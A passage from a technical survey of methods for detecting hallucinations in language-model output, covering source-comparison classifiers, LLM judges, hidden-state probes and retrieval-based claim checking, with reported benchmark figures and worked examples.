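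Taking the best score also means that one mistaken high score is enough to pass an unsupported sentence. A second version of SummaC instead sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a detector passes and the share of unsupported texts that it flags, so guessing gives 50%.

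Comparing single sentences can't confirm a claim that depends on two of them. If a source says "Ada Reyes directs the museum. The director was born in Lima", neither sentence alone supports "Ada Reyes was born in Lima". *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore, a later detector, splits the source into longer chunks of roughly 350 tokens, keeps the highest chunk score for each answer sentence, and averages those scores. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) presents a Russian version with overlapping chunks, so that a chunk boundary is less likely to separate two related sentences. Neither version can combine evidence from distant parts of a document.

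### Labels from human annotators

The most reliable labels come from people who read the answer beside its source. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 answers by giving six language models the same 2,965 inputs: 989 everyday questions with retrieved passages, 1,033 sets of business data to describe, and 943 news articles to summarise.

Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated passages in each answer, and a third review followed where they disagreed considerably. They sorted the passages into conflicts with the source and information with no basis in it, and labeled each one evident or subtle. For example, it is an evident conflict if the source says the best ultrasound pictures come between weeks 24 and 30 of pregnancy and the answer says between weeks 20 and 32. A statement that a restaurant takes credit cards has no basis if the source doesn't mention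 payment. It counts as a hallucination even if it is true, but a separate tag lets developers leave such cases out.

The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of marked passages. So even a good detector will disagree with some labels, especially about where an error begins and ends.

About 43% of the answers in RAGTruth contain a hallucination. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, open models from 2023, wrote nearly 90% of those answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the rest. A classifier trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mainly from the mistakes of older open models, which may differ from those of the model it checks.

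### Labels from deliberate corruption

Annotation is slow and expensive, so many developers create errors instead. They take a correct text, change it so that the source no longer supports it, and label the new version as unsupported. FactCC, a dataset that Laban and colleagues used, was built with rules such as negating a sentence and contains a million pairs of documents and summaries. Newer methods use a language model to write the wrong answers. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses this approach to train token classifiers for languages including Danish and Icelandic.

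The classifier may learn to recognise the corruption instead of comparing the text with the source. Suppose a training set has 5,000 correct sentences and 5,000 corrupted ones made by inserting "not". If 5% of the correct sentences also contain "not", a classifier that flags every "not" will be right 97.5% of the time without using the source. Training encourages this shortcut because it reduces the penalty for wrong answers. In use, the classifier would miss invented dates and names, and would flag correct sentences that contain "not". Training errors written by a language model may leave less obvious traces, such as a typical length or choice of words.

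Laban and colleagues cite indirect evidence of this problem from a study by Cao and colleagues. A model trained to correct summaries with errors inserted by rules did not transfer well to the errors that real summarisers make. The evidence is indirect because the model corrected errors rather than detecting them. Niu and colleagues also warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones.

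One way to test for shortcuts is to train a classifier on the answers alone, without the sources. If it still separates corrupted from correct answers much better than chance, the wording probably reveals which answers were corrupted. The classifier can also use general knowledge to spot errors, so the test works best on facts it can't have learned.

Training on corrupted examples is safer when the trained part of the classifier doesn't take the text as input. The second version of SummaC learned its 50 weights from 10,000 FactCC examples, but it applies those weights only to entailment scores, so it could not learn to treat the word "not" as a sign of an error.

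### MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) avoids part of the problem by changing the source instead of the claim. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together, like the two about Ada Reyes. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences, so it supports the claim. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one of the sentences and checks that the fact no longer follows.

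The same claim therefore appears with both labels, so its wording alone can't determine which label is correct. The classifier has to read the document and combine information from its sentences.

Documents written by GPT-4 may differ from real ones, so a second method starts with documents written by people. GPT-4 summarises part of a document, software removes sentences from that part one at a time, and GPT-4 labels which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. A classifier trained on these labels may copy GPT-4's mistakes.

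The best of the original models, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a set of difficult entailment problems. In their own tests on ten datasets, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost about $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

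Splitting sentences into claims before checking them reduced MiniCheck-FT5's accuracy to 73.3%. But MiniCheck outputs scores without explanations, so splitting may still help a reviewer find an error.

### HHEM

Vectara, a company that sells a RAG platform, publishes an open detector called HHEM-2.1-Open. It has about 110 million parameters, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. Vectara says the model can check a 2,000-token input in about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Vectara trained the first version, HHEM-1.0, on five public datasets, including entailment and fact-checking examples. The model card for HHEM-2.1-Open doesn't list its training data.

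HHEM takes a source and a text and returns a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). With "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" as the source, "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores 0.05, so the model doesn't simply count shared words. With "I am in California" as the source, "I am in United States" scores only 0.65, although it certainly follows, so the scores are not reliable as probabilities.

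In Vectara's tests on RAGTruth, HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 74% on question answering and 64% on summaries, about the same as an early version of GPT-4. It found only 32% of the hallucinated summaries, although 76% of those it flagged were hallucinated. (These two measures are called recall and precision.)

Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the open model with HHEM-2.3, which the company sells. Across different source lengths, HHEM-2.3 found at least 76% of the hallucinated RAGTruth summaries, while the open model found at most 38%. The open model's median score for these summaries was at least 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 passes most of them. A higher threshold would catch more but would also flag more correct summaries.

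Vectara attributes the gap mainly to HHEM-2.3's better handling of long sources, but its own results are mixed. When the source was longer than 4,608 characters, the open model's recall fell from 53% to 33% on summaries of media interviews but rose from 35% to 67% on summaries of meetings.

### LettuceDetect

LettuceDetect scores each token in an answer, so it can highlight the words that lack support. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained versions with 150 million and 396 million parameters on RAGTruth. The model reads the source, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens, but only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss. When checking an answer, the software marks tokens with a hallucination probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring ones into a single passage.

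Kovács and Recski report that the larger version of LettuceDetect has an F1 of 79% when judging whole answers, against 63% for GPT-4-turbo with a prompt. For finding the exact passages, LettuceDetect scored 59% and GPT-4-turbo 28%. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, did better on whole answers, at 84%, but LettuceDetect is much faster, processing 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU.

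LettuceDetect's F1 varied widely by task, from 89% on business descriptions to 70% on question answering and 60% on summaries. High scores are easier to get on the business descriptions because about two-thirds of them contain a hallucination. GPT-4-turbo had an F1 of 78% on them, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 64%, which is roughly what a detector would get by flagging everything.

LettuceDetect was also trained and tested on answers from the same six models and three tasks. This gave it an advantage over GPT-4-turbo, which was only prompted.

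### Independent tests of the small detectors

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck against large language models on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. They had four large models check the human labels and then inspected 344 disputed cases themselves. They found that 117 labels were wrong and another 159 examples were ambiguous.

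Before Seo and colleagues fixed these problems, MiniCheck ranked second of nine models. Afterwards, it ranked fifth, with an F1 (averaged over both labels) of 81%, compared with 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85% for OpenAI's o1. The correction may have favoured large models, because a label could change only if at least one of the four large models used to check the labels disputed it. They left those four out of the ranking, but other large models may make similar judgements.

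*HalluDetect* (2025) reports a harder test, on the answers of a legal chatbot. LettuceDetect found 97% of the hallucinations and HHEM-2.1 found 98%, but only 31% and 28% of their alarms were correct. Many false alarms came from suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as a statement that a doctor should have given the correct medicine. These remarks aren't in the source, but they don't need its support because they aren't factual claims. HalluDetect's own detector filters them out. About 55% of its alarms were correct, and it found 81% or 94% of the hallucinations, depending on the language model it used. The detector's results come from its own developers.

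HHEM missed two-thirds of the hallucinated summaries in Vectara's test, but here it flagged nearly all the hallucinations, along with many correct answers. A threshold that works in one application may therefore be useless in another.

### Asking a large model to judge

A typical prompt for the judge contains the source, one claim, a definition of "supported", and a yes-or-no question about whether the source supports the claim. The developer can get a finer score by reading the probability of "yes", as in P(True), or by repeating the question and counting the "yes" answers.

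Adding examples to the prompt usually helps. Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples, which improved the results of 11 of the 12 large models they tested. o1 with these examples had the best overall result. Seo and colleagues suggest that instructions alone can't easily cover all the unusual cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's FaithJudge, which also gives the judge examples, in this case hallucinations that people have annotated.

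A language model used to judge text without examples may be far too strict. GPT-4-turbo flagged 98% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. These tests used older models, so a current model may do better.

A judge may also share the errors of the model it checks, especially if the two are closely related. In RAGTruth, some models treated an empty field in the business data as "no". A judge that does the same will miss the error when an answer says that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi but the Wi-Fi field is empty. Small detectors can have this problem too if a large model produced their training labels.

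Judges may also favour text in their own style. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, which makes this plausible but doesn't show that a judge can recognise its own style without being told who wrote the answer. Using a judge from another company should reduce both risks, but two models can still make the same mistake.

### Scattered evidence, numbers and negation

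Good benchmark results may be weak evidence that a classifier can judge claims that require reasoning. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) analyzed GPT-4o-mini's explanations of its verdicts on about 30,000 examples from nine datasets. In most cases, the model only had to find a passage that matched the claim. Even in the dataset with the most step-by-step checking, only about 0.9% of examples involved it. The analysis may exaggerate this pattern because it left out the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which were probably harder.

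Classifiers can make mistakes when a claim and its source use different units. Given a source that says water boils at 212°F, MiniCheck 7B rejected the claim that it boils at 100°C. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write out its reasoning. That model accepted the claim, but its reasoning included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F. Both models performed close to chance on claims that required arithmetic.

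The smaller model's errors varied by subject. On scientific claims, 41% of the errors came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the source didn't mention the number of genomes. Another 33% were mistakes about negation or time. On mathematical claims, 43% of the errors were arithmetic mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a larger model might make different errors.

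Claims that depend on several passages are also difficult to check. MiniCheck 7B fell well behind o1 on two datasets that require reasoning across passages. However, Seo and colleagues found that training small models on synthetic examples of this reasoning improved them a lot. The task remains hard for large models. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether models can check statements from peer reviews against the scientific papers they discuss. On two sets of claims whose evidence was spread across the paper, the best model was right only 44% and 54% of the time.

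Many of the remaining errors have simpler causes. *Peerify* examined 150 errors on claims with known answers. In 55% of them, the model had the right passage but rejected the claim because a small detail, such as an exact count, was missing. In another 36%, the search had not found the passage, so the model was right that the evidence it was given didn't support the claim. A clearer instruction about minor details may therefore help more than a model that reasons better.

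### Other languages

Many small detectors work only in English. MiniCheck was trained entirely on English and was not systematically tested in other languages. HHEM-2.1-Open supports only English, while the commercial HHEM-2.3 covers 11 languages. LettuceDetect has versions for several languages, and *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) retrains it for Turkish.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that on two sets of questions in Bengali and Urdu, the language models' accuracy was as much as 45–90% lower than in English, but the detectors' AUROC was usually only about 5–10% lower. Those detectors use the model's internal activations, so the results may not apply to a classifier that has to understand the text and has learned only from English examples.

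### Facts about the world

A classifier can judge whether an answer is faithful to its source by comparing the two, but the text alone may not reveal a factual error. For example, the wording of "3 July" doesn't show that it is the wrong birthday for Adam Tauman Kalai. Without a source, a classifier can use only the facts it learned in training and general patterns, such as that exact dates about obscure people tend to be wrong. A larger classifier has learned more facts, but it is likely to lack the same rare ones as the model it checks.

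To detect factuality errors, a developer has to give the classifier reliable evidence about the particular claim. When the source text is "The capital of France is Berlin", HHEM-2.1-Open gives "The capital of France is Paris" a score of 0.01. The low score is correct as a measure of faithfulness to the source, even though the claim is true.

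## Training a classifier on the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state as input, instead of text, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is false. A classifier that reads only the text "3 July" can't determine whether it is the right birthday, but the model's hidden states may differ depending on whether it had learned the date or was guessing. The probe looks for such differences.

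### Why hidden states might reveal an error

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs some representation of whether a statement is true to predict what follows it. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of other planets.

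A model can still write the false statement because it produces one token at a time and can't go back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible start to a sentence, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it leaves few true endings. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest. Once a model has written "Tiztoutine has a population of", it has to produce a number, even if its training data didn't include one for this Moroccan town. The software may also draw an unlikely token by chance. In all these cases, the hidden states after the error may contain evidence of it that doesn't appear in the output.

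If a model never learned a fact, its hidden states can't contain the right answer, but they may show that the model lacks it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found directions in hidden-state space that correspond to whether a model knows a person or thing. These directions also affect whether the model answers or declines.

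### Training and applying a probe

The developer has the model answer a set of questions, labels each answer as correct or hallucinated, and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. This is often the last token of the answer, because its hidden state can draw on the whole text. The probe learns to predict the labels from these hidden states, while the model's weights stay fixed. In use, the probe scores each new hidden state as the model computes it.

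The simplest probe is a logistic one:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, and training chooses the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, and training gave weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The hidden state (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) would score σ(1.1), or 0.75, and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) would score σ(−1.1), or 0.25. The weights define a direction, and the score depends only on how far the hidden state lies along it.

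A small neural network can also learn patterns that don't lie along one direction. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes capture only shallow patterns and reports better detection with a nonlinear probe. But a larger probe can fit more peculiarities of its training data. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a logistic probe has 4,097 parameters, while Azaria and Mitchell's network has about 1.1 million.

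The best layer varies. Early layers mostly process low-level features of the text, and the last ones largely work on predicting the next token, so developers usually try several layers in the middle and later parts of the model. They should choose between these layers using data that isn't in the final test.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell called their probe SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For each test, they trained the probe on five topics and evaluated it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

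Half the statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. SAPLMA averaged 71% with the hidden states of OPT-6.7b and 83% with those of Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the statements, with a few labelled examples, gave 54%. SAPLMA's figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of five layers did best in the test. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, perhaps because its training data contained more about cities.

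The probe's scores could also rank sentences differently from sequence probability. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

SAPLMA did worse on statements that a model had written itself, the kind a hallucination detector has to judge. On 245 statements from OPT-6.7b, which three people had checked, its accuracy was 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of the statements as true, although only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of these statements to choose a stricter threshold, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71% at the best layer, the 28th. The 20th layer had been best on the original statements.

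### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

SAPLMA needs statements that someone has labelled true or false. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training a logistic probe to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they have the model write one answer and record its hidden state, then sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate the entropy from those ten. They use a threshold to divide the questions into high and low entropy, and train the probe to predict a question's group from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer to each new question.

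The probes predicted the entropy group with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They did almost as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore decline to answer without first generating a response.

Kossen and colleagues compared entropy probes with probes trained on correctness labels. The two detected wrong answers about equally well on the kinds of question used in training. On question sets left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and the length of the answers. This may be because a correctness probe learns which subjects the model is good at, which helps little on a new subject.

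Sampling ten answers and calculating semantic entropy directly still worked better than the probe, but took about ten times as much computation. Both methods miss errors that the model would repeat in every sample.

### Flagging invented names and dates in long answers

Azaria and Mitchell warn that hidden states late in a long answer may mix information from several statements, some true and some false. Obeso and colleagues label and score individual tokens instead of whole answers. They look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear start and end, and a detector can flag it before the sentence ends.

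Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by finding the entities in long answers and searching the web for evidence. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with errors inserted into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The procedure counted entities with too little evidence as hallucinated, so the probe may have learned partly to flag obscure entities.

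An entity can have several tokens but only one wrong one, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by penalizing the probe's errors on every token and gradually shifts the penalty to the highest-scoring token in each entity. If the tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the entity's score is 0.9, and the two low scores add little to the loss.

Obeso and colleagues trained a logistic probe and a version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. The AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B were:

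| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Logistic probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, mathematical reasoning | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included answers to LongFact and TriviaQA questions but none from HealthBench or MATH, so the MATH result is good evidence that the signal extends beyond names and dates. The logistic probe's lead was less consistent on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy beat it on TriviaQA by 0.938 to 0.918. The long-answer results may also overstate the probes' advantage, because the probes, unlike the entropy scores, could learn patterns specific to the labelling procedure.

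The probe with adapters found about 70% of the invented entities in long answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. The method is also poorly suited to false claims that link real entities, such as a real scientist and a university where she never worked. It wasn't designed to find conflicts with a supplied document.

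Adapters change the model's output as well as the probe's input, whereas a probe without adapters doesn't affect the output. Obeso and colleagues limited the change in output by penalising differences from the original model's token probabilities. With a strong penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's general performance was almost unchanged, and the probe's AUROC on LongFact was still 0.89.

### Scores that need no labels

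EigenScore uses hidden states without training anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample ten answers and take the hidden state of each one's last token at the middle layer. They then compute a matrix Σ of the covariances between these hidden states, which shows how closely the answers resemble each other. For K answers, the score is

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI),

where I is the identity matrix and α is 0.001, which keeps the determinant above zero. Suppose there are two answers, each with a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.99, they are nearly the same and the score is −1.91. If it is 0, they are unrelated and the score is about 0. A higher score therefore means more disagreement.

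With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, compared with 0.75 for a method that compares the wording of the answers. On TriviaQA it scored 0.83, slightly below perplexity at 0.84. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* found EigenScore and semantic entropy almost level, with both averaging 0.75 to 0.77 across three models. Using hidden states may therefore improve little on comparing the answers' meanings, though it removes the need for an entailment model. The paper's own score, effective rank, estimates how many distinct meanings the hidden states contain, and beat EigenScore by less than 0.01.

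Chen and colleagues clipped the most extreme activations near the end of the model to make it less overconfident and so reduce errors that recur in every sample. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by only about 0.01.

HaloScope (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) builds a detector from the model's unlabelled answers, but the developer still needs some labelled answers to test it.

### Transfer to other subjects and languages

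Probes often do much worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained SAPLMA-style probes on three sets of general questions and tested them on the biomedical set BioASQ. Across four models, these probes had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for probes trained on BioASQ.

Their method, QAOD, removes the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's. If the question's hidden state were (1, 0) and the answer's were (3, 2), the probe would get (0, 2). They reason that the removed part mostly reflects the subject. QAOD also selects the layers and individual activations that best separate correct from incorrect answers. It reached 0.72 to 0.78 on BioASQ without any biomedical training examples.

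Removing the question's direction accounts for only part of this gain. With the selection step alone, the answer's hidden states gave 0.66 for Qwen3-14B and 0.72 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Removing the question's direction raised these to 0.77 and 0.78. These results come from a single training run per model, so small differences may not be reliable.

CrossHallu tests transfer between English and Arabic. Alansari and colleagues trained detectors for six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on an Arabic translation of it, and on HalluScore, a separate Arabic set. The detectors used measurements of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, along with token probabilities, so this isn't a direct test of a probe like SAPLMA. Averaging the AUROC figures over the six models gives:

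| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Detectors generally lost more performance when the language changed than when the question set changed within Arabic, but the models differed widely. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English scored 0.78 on the Arabic translation, the same as one trained in Arabic. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors transferred between the two languages scored 0.43 in one direction and 0.44 in the other, worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on many languages represent English and Arabic more similarly, though six models are too few to be sure.

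Each test set had only about 200 answers, and most of the HalluScore answers were hallucinations, so those figures depend on few correct answers. The separate rescaling for each language used the whole test set, so a developer would first have to collect a batch of answers in the new language, although the answers wouldn't need labels.

### What a successful probe detects

A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain something that correlates with errors. It might be the model's own uncertainty, the difficulty or subject of the question, or some feature of the text, such as an unusual word.

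Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty by adding to each TriviaQA question a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, fell too, although its training examples had no such passages. The questions were the same, so the probe must have responded to something other than the questions. Adding an irrelevant passage instead would show whether the probe reacts just to having more text.

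To test how much the question influences a probe's score, a developer can train a probe on the question's hidden state alone. This probe gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can detect only which questions are likely to cause errors. Yao and colleagues found that it transferred to BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.71 for Qwen3-14B and 0.73 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.66 and 0.72 for a probe trained on the answer's hidden state. Much of a probe's apparent ability to detect errors may therefore come from estimating how difficult the question is.

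A classifier can also use the type of question as a shortcut. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because they have few possible answers. Kossen and colleagues think this explains why classifiers could predict semantic entropy very well on BioASQ even from early layers of Llama 2 7B. A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so the classifier can't rely on the question's type or difficulty.

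Azaria and Mitchell tested whether wording alone could identify true statements by training the same classifier on representations from BERT, a smaller and older language model. Its accuracy was only 54%, so wording alone was little help, but BERT probably also knows fewer facts, so this control doesn't fully separate wording from knowledge. They also shuffled the training labels, which reduced accuracy on the training data from 86% to 62.5%. This suggests that the classifier wasn't simply memorising examples, but it doesn't show which pattern it had learned.

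Other results suggest that probes do respond to wording. SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% chance of being true, but only 5% when "basketball player" was replaced with the rare synonym "basketeer". *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that SAPLMA was trained only on affirmative statements, and reports that later researchers concluded it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in that data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of statements and concludes that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance. A developer can run a similar check by seeing whether scores flip when statements are negated and stay about the same when they are reworded.

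Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could detect errors in another model's answers, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. Such a probe has no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, so it must be using features of the text or the knowledge of the model that processes it. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that knowledge matters, although their adapters also had more parameters.

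### Access, retraining and cost

A developer normally can't probe a model that is available only through an API. But probes also work on text written by other models, so the developer could pass the closed model's answers through an open model and probe the open model's activations. This adds the cost of running a second model.

A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe whenever the model changes, but can often reuse the labelled answers. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own. The developer is more likely to need new labels for new subjects, as the BioASQ results show, and for longer answers. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes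 trained only on long ones had an AUROC less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

The main argument for using probes despite these limits is that they need so little computation that they can check every token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a logistic probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs billions. Even QAOD, which is more elaborate, took 0.013 seconds per answer in Yao and colleagues' test, about 2% of the time needed to generate the answer.

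Obeso and colleagues used this speed to stop an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping answers this way made the remaining ones more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a long answer contains 40 correct entities and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. A system that stopped at the first alarm would reject nearly every such answer, even if it contained no errors. It would be more useful to let the model finish and have someone look up the flagged names and dates, about four in this case.

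## Retrieving evidence and checking each claim

When a probe flags a name or date in a long answer, someone still has to look it up. Retrieval-based detectors automate the lookup. They split an answer into claims, search for documents about each one, and use a verifier to decide whether the documents support it. The verifier is usually one of the trained classifiers or prompted models that compare a text with a source, but here the detector has to find the source itself.

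### From a biography to a list of verdicts

Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented botanist:

> Marta Lindqvist was a botanist, born in Uppsala in 1871. She joined the Norrvik Museum in 1905 and described three new species of moss. Her drawings are the finest in its collection.

A detector might reach these verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marta Lindqvist was a botanist. | Museum staff list | Supported |
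| Marta Lindqvist was born in Uppsala. | Biographical dictionary | Supported |
| Marta Lindqvist was born in 1871. | The dictionary gives 1873 | Contradicted |
| Marta Lindqvist joined the Norrvik Museum in 1905. | Museum staff list | Supported |
| Marta Lindqvist described three new species of moss. | Nothing relevant | No evidence found |
| The Norrvik Museum has drawings by Marta Lindqvist. | Museum catalogue | Supported |

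A different splitting rule would give different results. If the biography's first sentence were checked as one claim, the wrong year would make the whole sentence false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Splitting a statement into too many claims can count one error several times. In an example from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a checker split a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If it weren't a museum, three of the four would be false. Other statements lose their meaning when split, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

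Language models usually split text into claims accurately. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 needed more context to make sense. However, this check can't reveal claims that the model failed to extract.

The detector also has to rewrite claims so that they make sense alone, because a search for "She joined the museum in 1905" doesn't specify the person or the museum. It can rewrite each claim with a separate model call, or give the model the surrounding text when extracting claims. Song and colleagues' VeriScore does the latter and includes up to three sentences before the current one and one after it.

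VeriScore keeps claims that describe a single event or state, and drops opinions, advice and fiction. An opinion can still imply a claim that the detector can check. For example, "Her drawings are the finest", said of a museum's collection, implies that the museum has some of her drawings. VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from stories. Annotators preferred its claims to those of SAFE, an earlier checker, in 334 of 360 comparisons. But Song and colleagues left out SAFE's step for discarding irrelevant claims, and including it might have narrowed the gap.

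The simplest search query is the claim itself. A model can also write the queries and revise them after seeing the results. For example, a search for "Marta Lindqvist described three new species of moss" might find nothing, while "Lindqvist moss species 1908" finds a botanical catalogue. The detector can search either a fixed collection, such as Wikipedia, or the whole web, where search engines often return only short extracts called snippets. In VeriScore's human evaluation, 35.6% of the top-ranked search results supported or contradicted the claim, compared with 13.3% of those ranked last.

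### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports:

FActScore = (supported claims) / (all claims).

The Lindqvist biography would score 4/6, or 0.67. A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. The formula weights every claim equally and assumes the source doesn't contradict itself.

Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues then automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true. The best version of the automated check for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but the best version differed between systems. The two versions they recommend were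 off by 0.4 to 9.9 points.

A checker can also get the total right while misjudging individual claims. Suppose five of ten claims are true, and the checker accepts three of the true ones and two of the false ones. It reports the correct score of 50%, but four of its verdicts are wrong. This is acceptable for comparing models, but a hallucination detector needs to get the individual claims right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model did, but its totals were often worse because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its mistakes did not cancel out.

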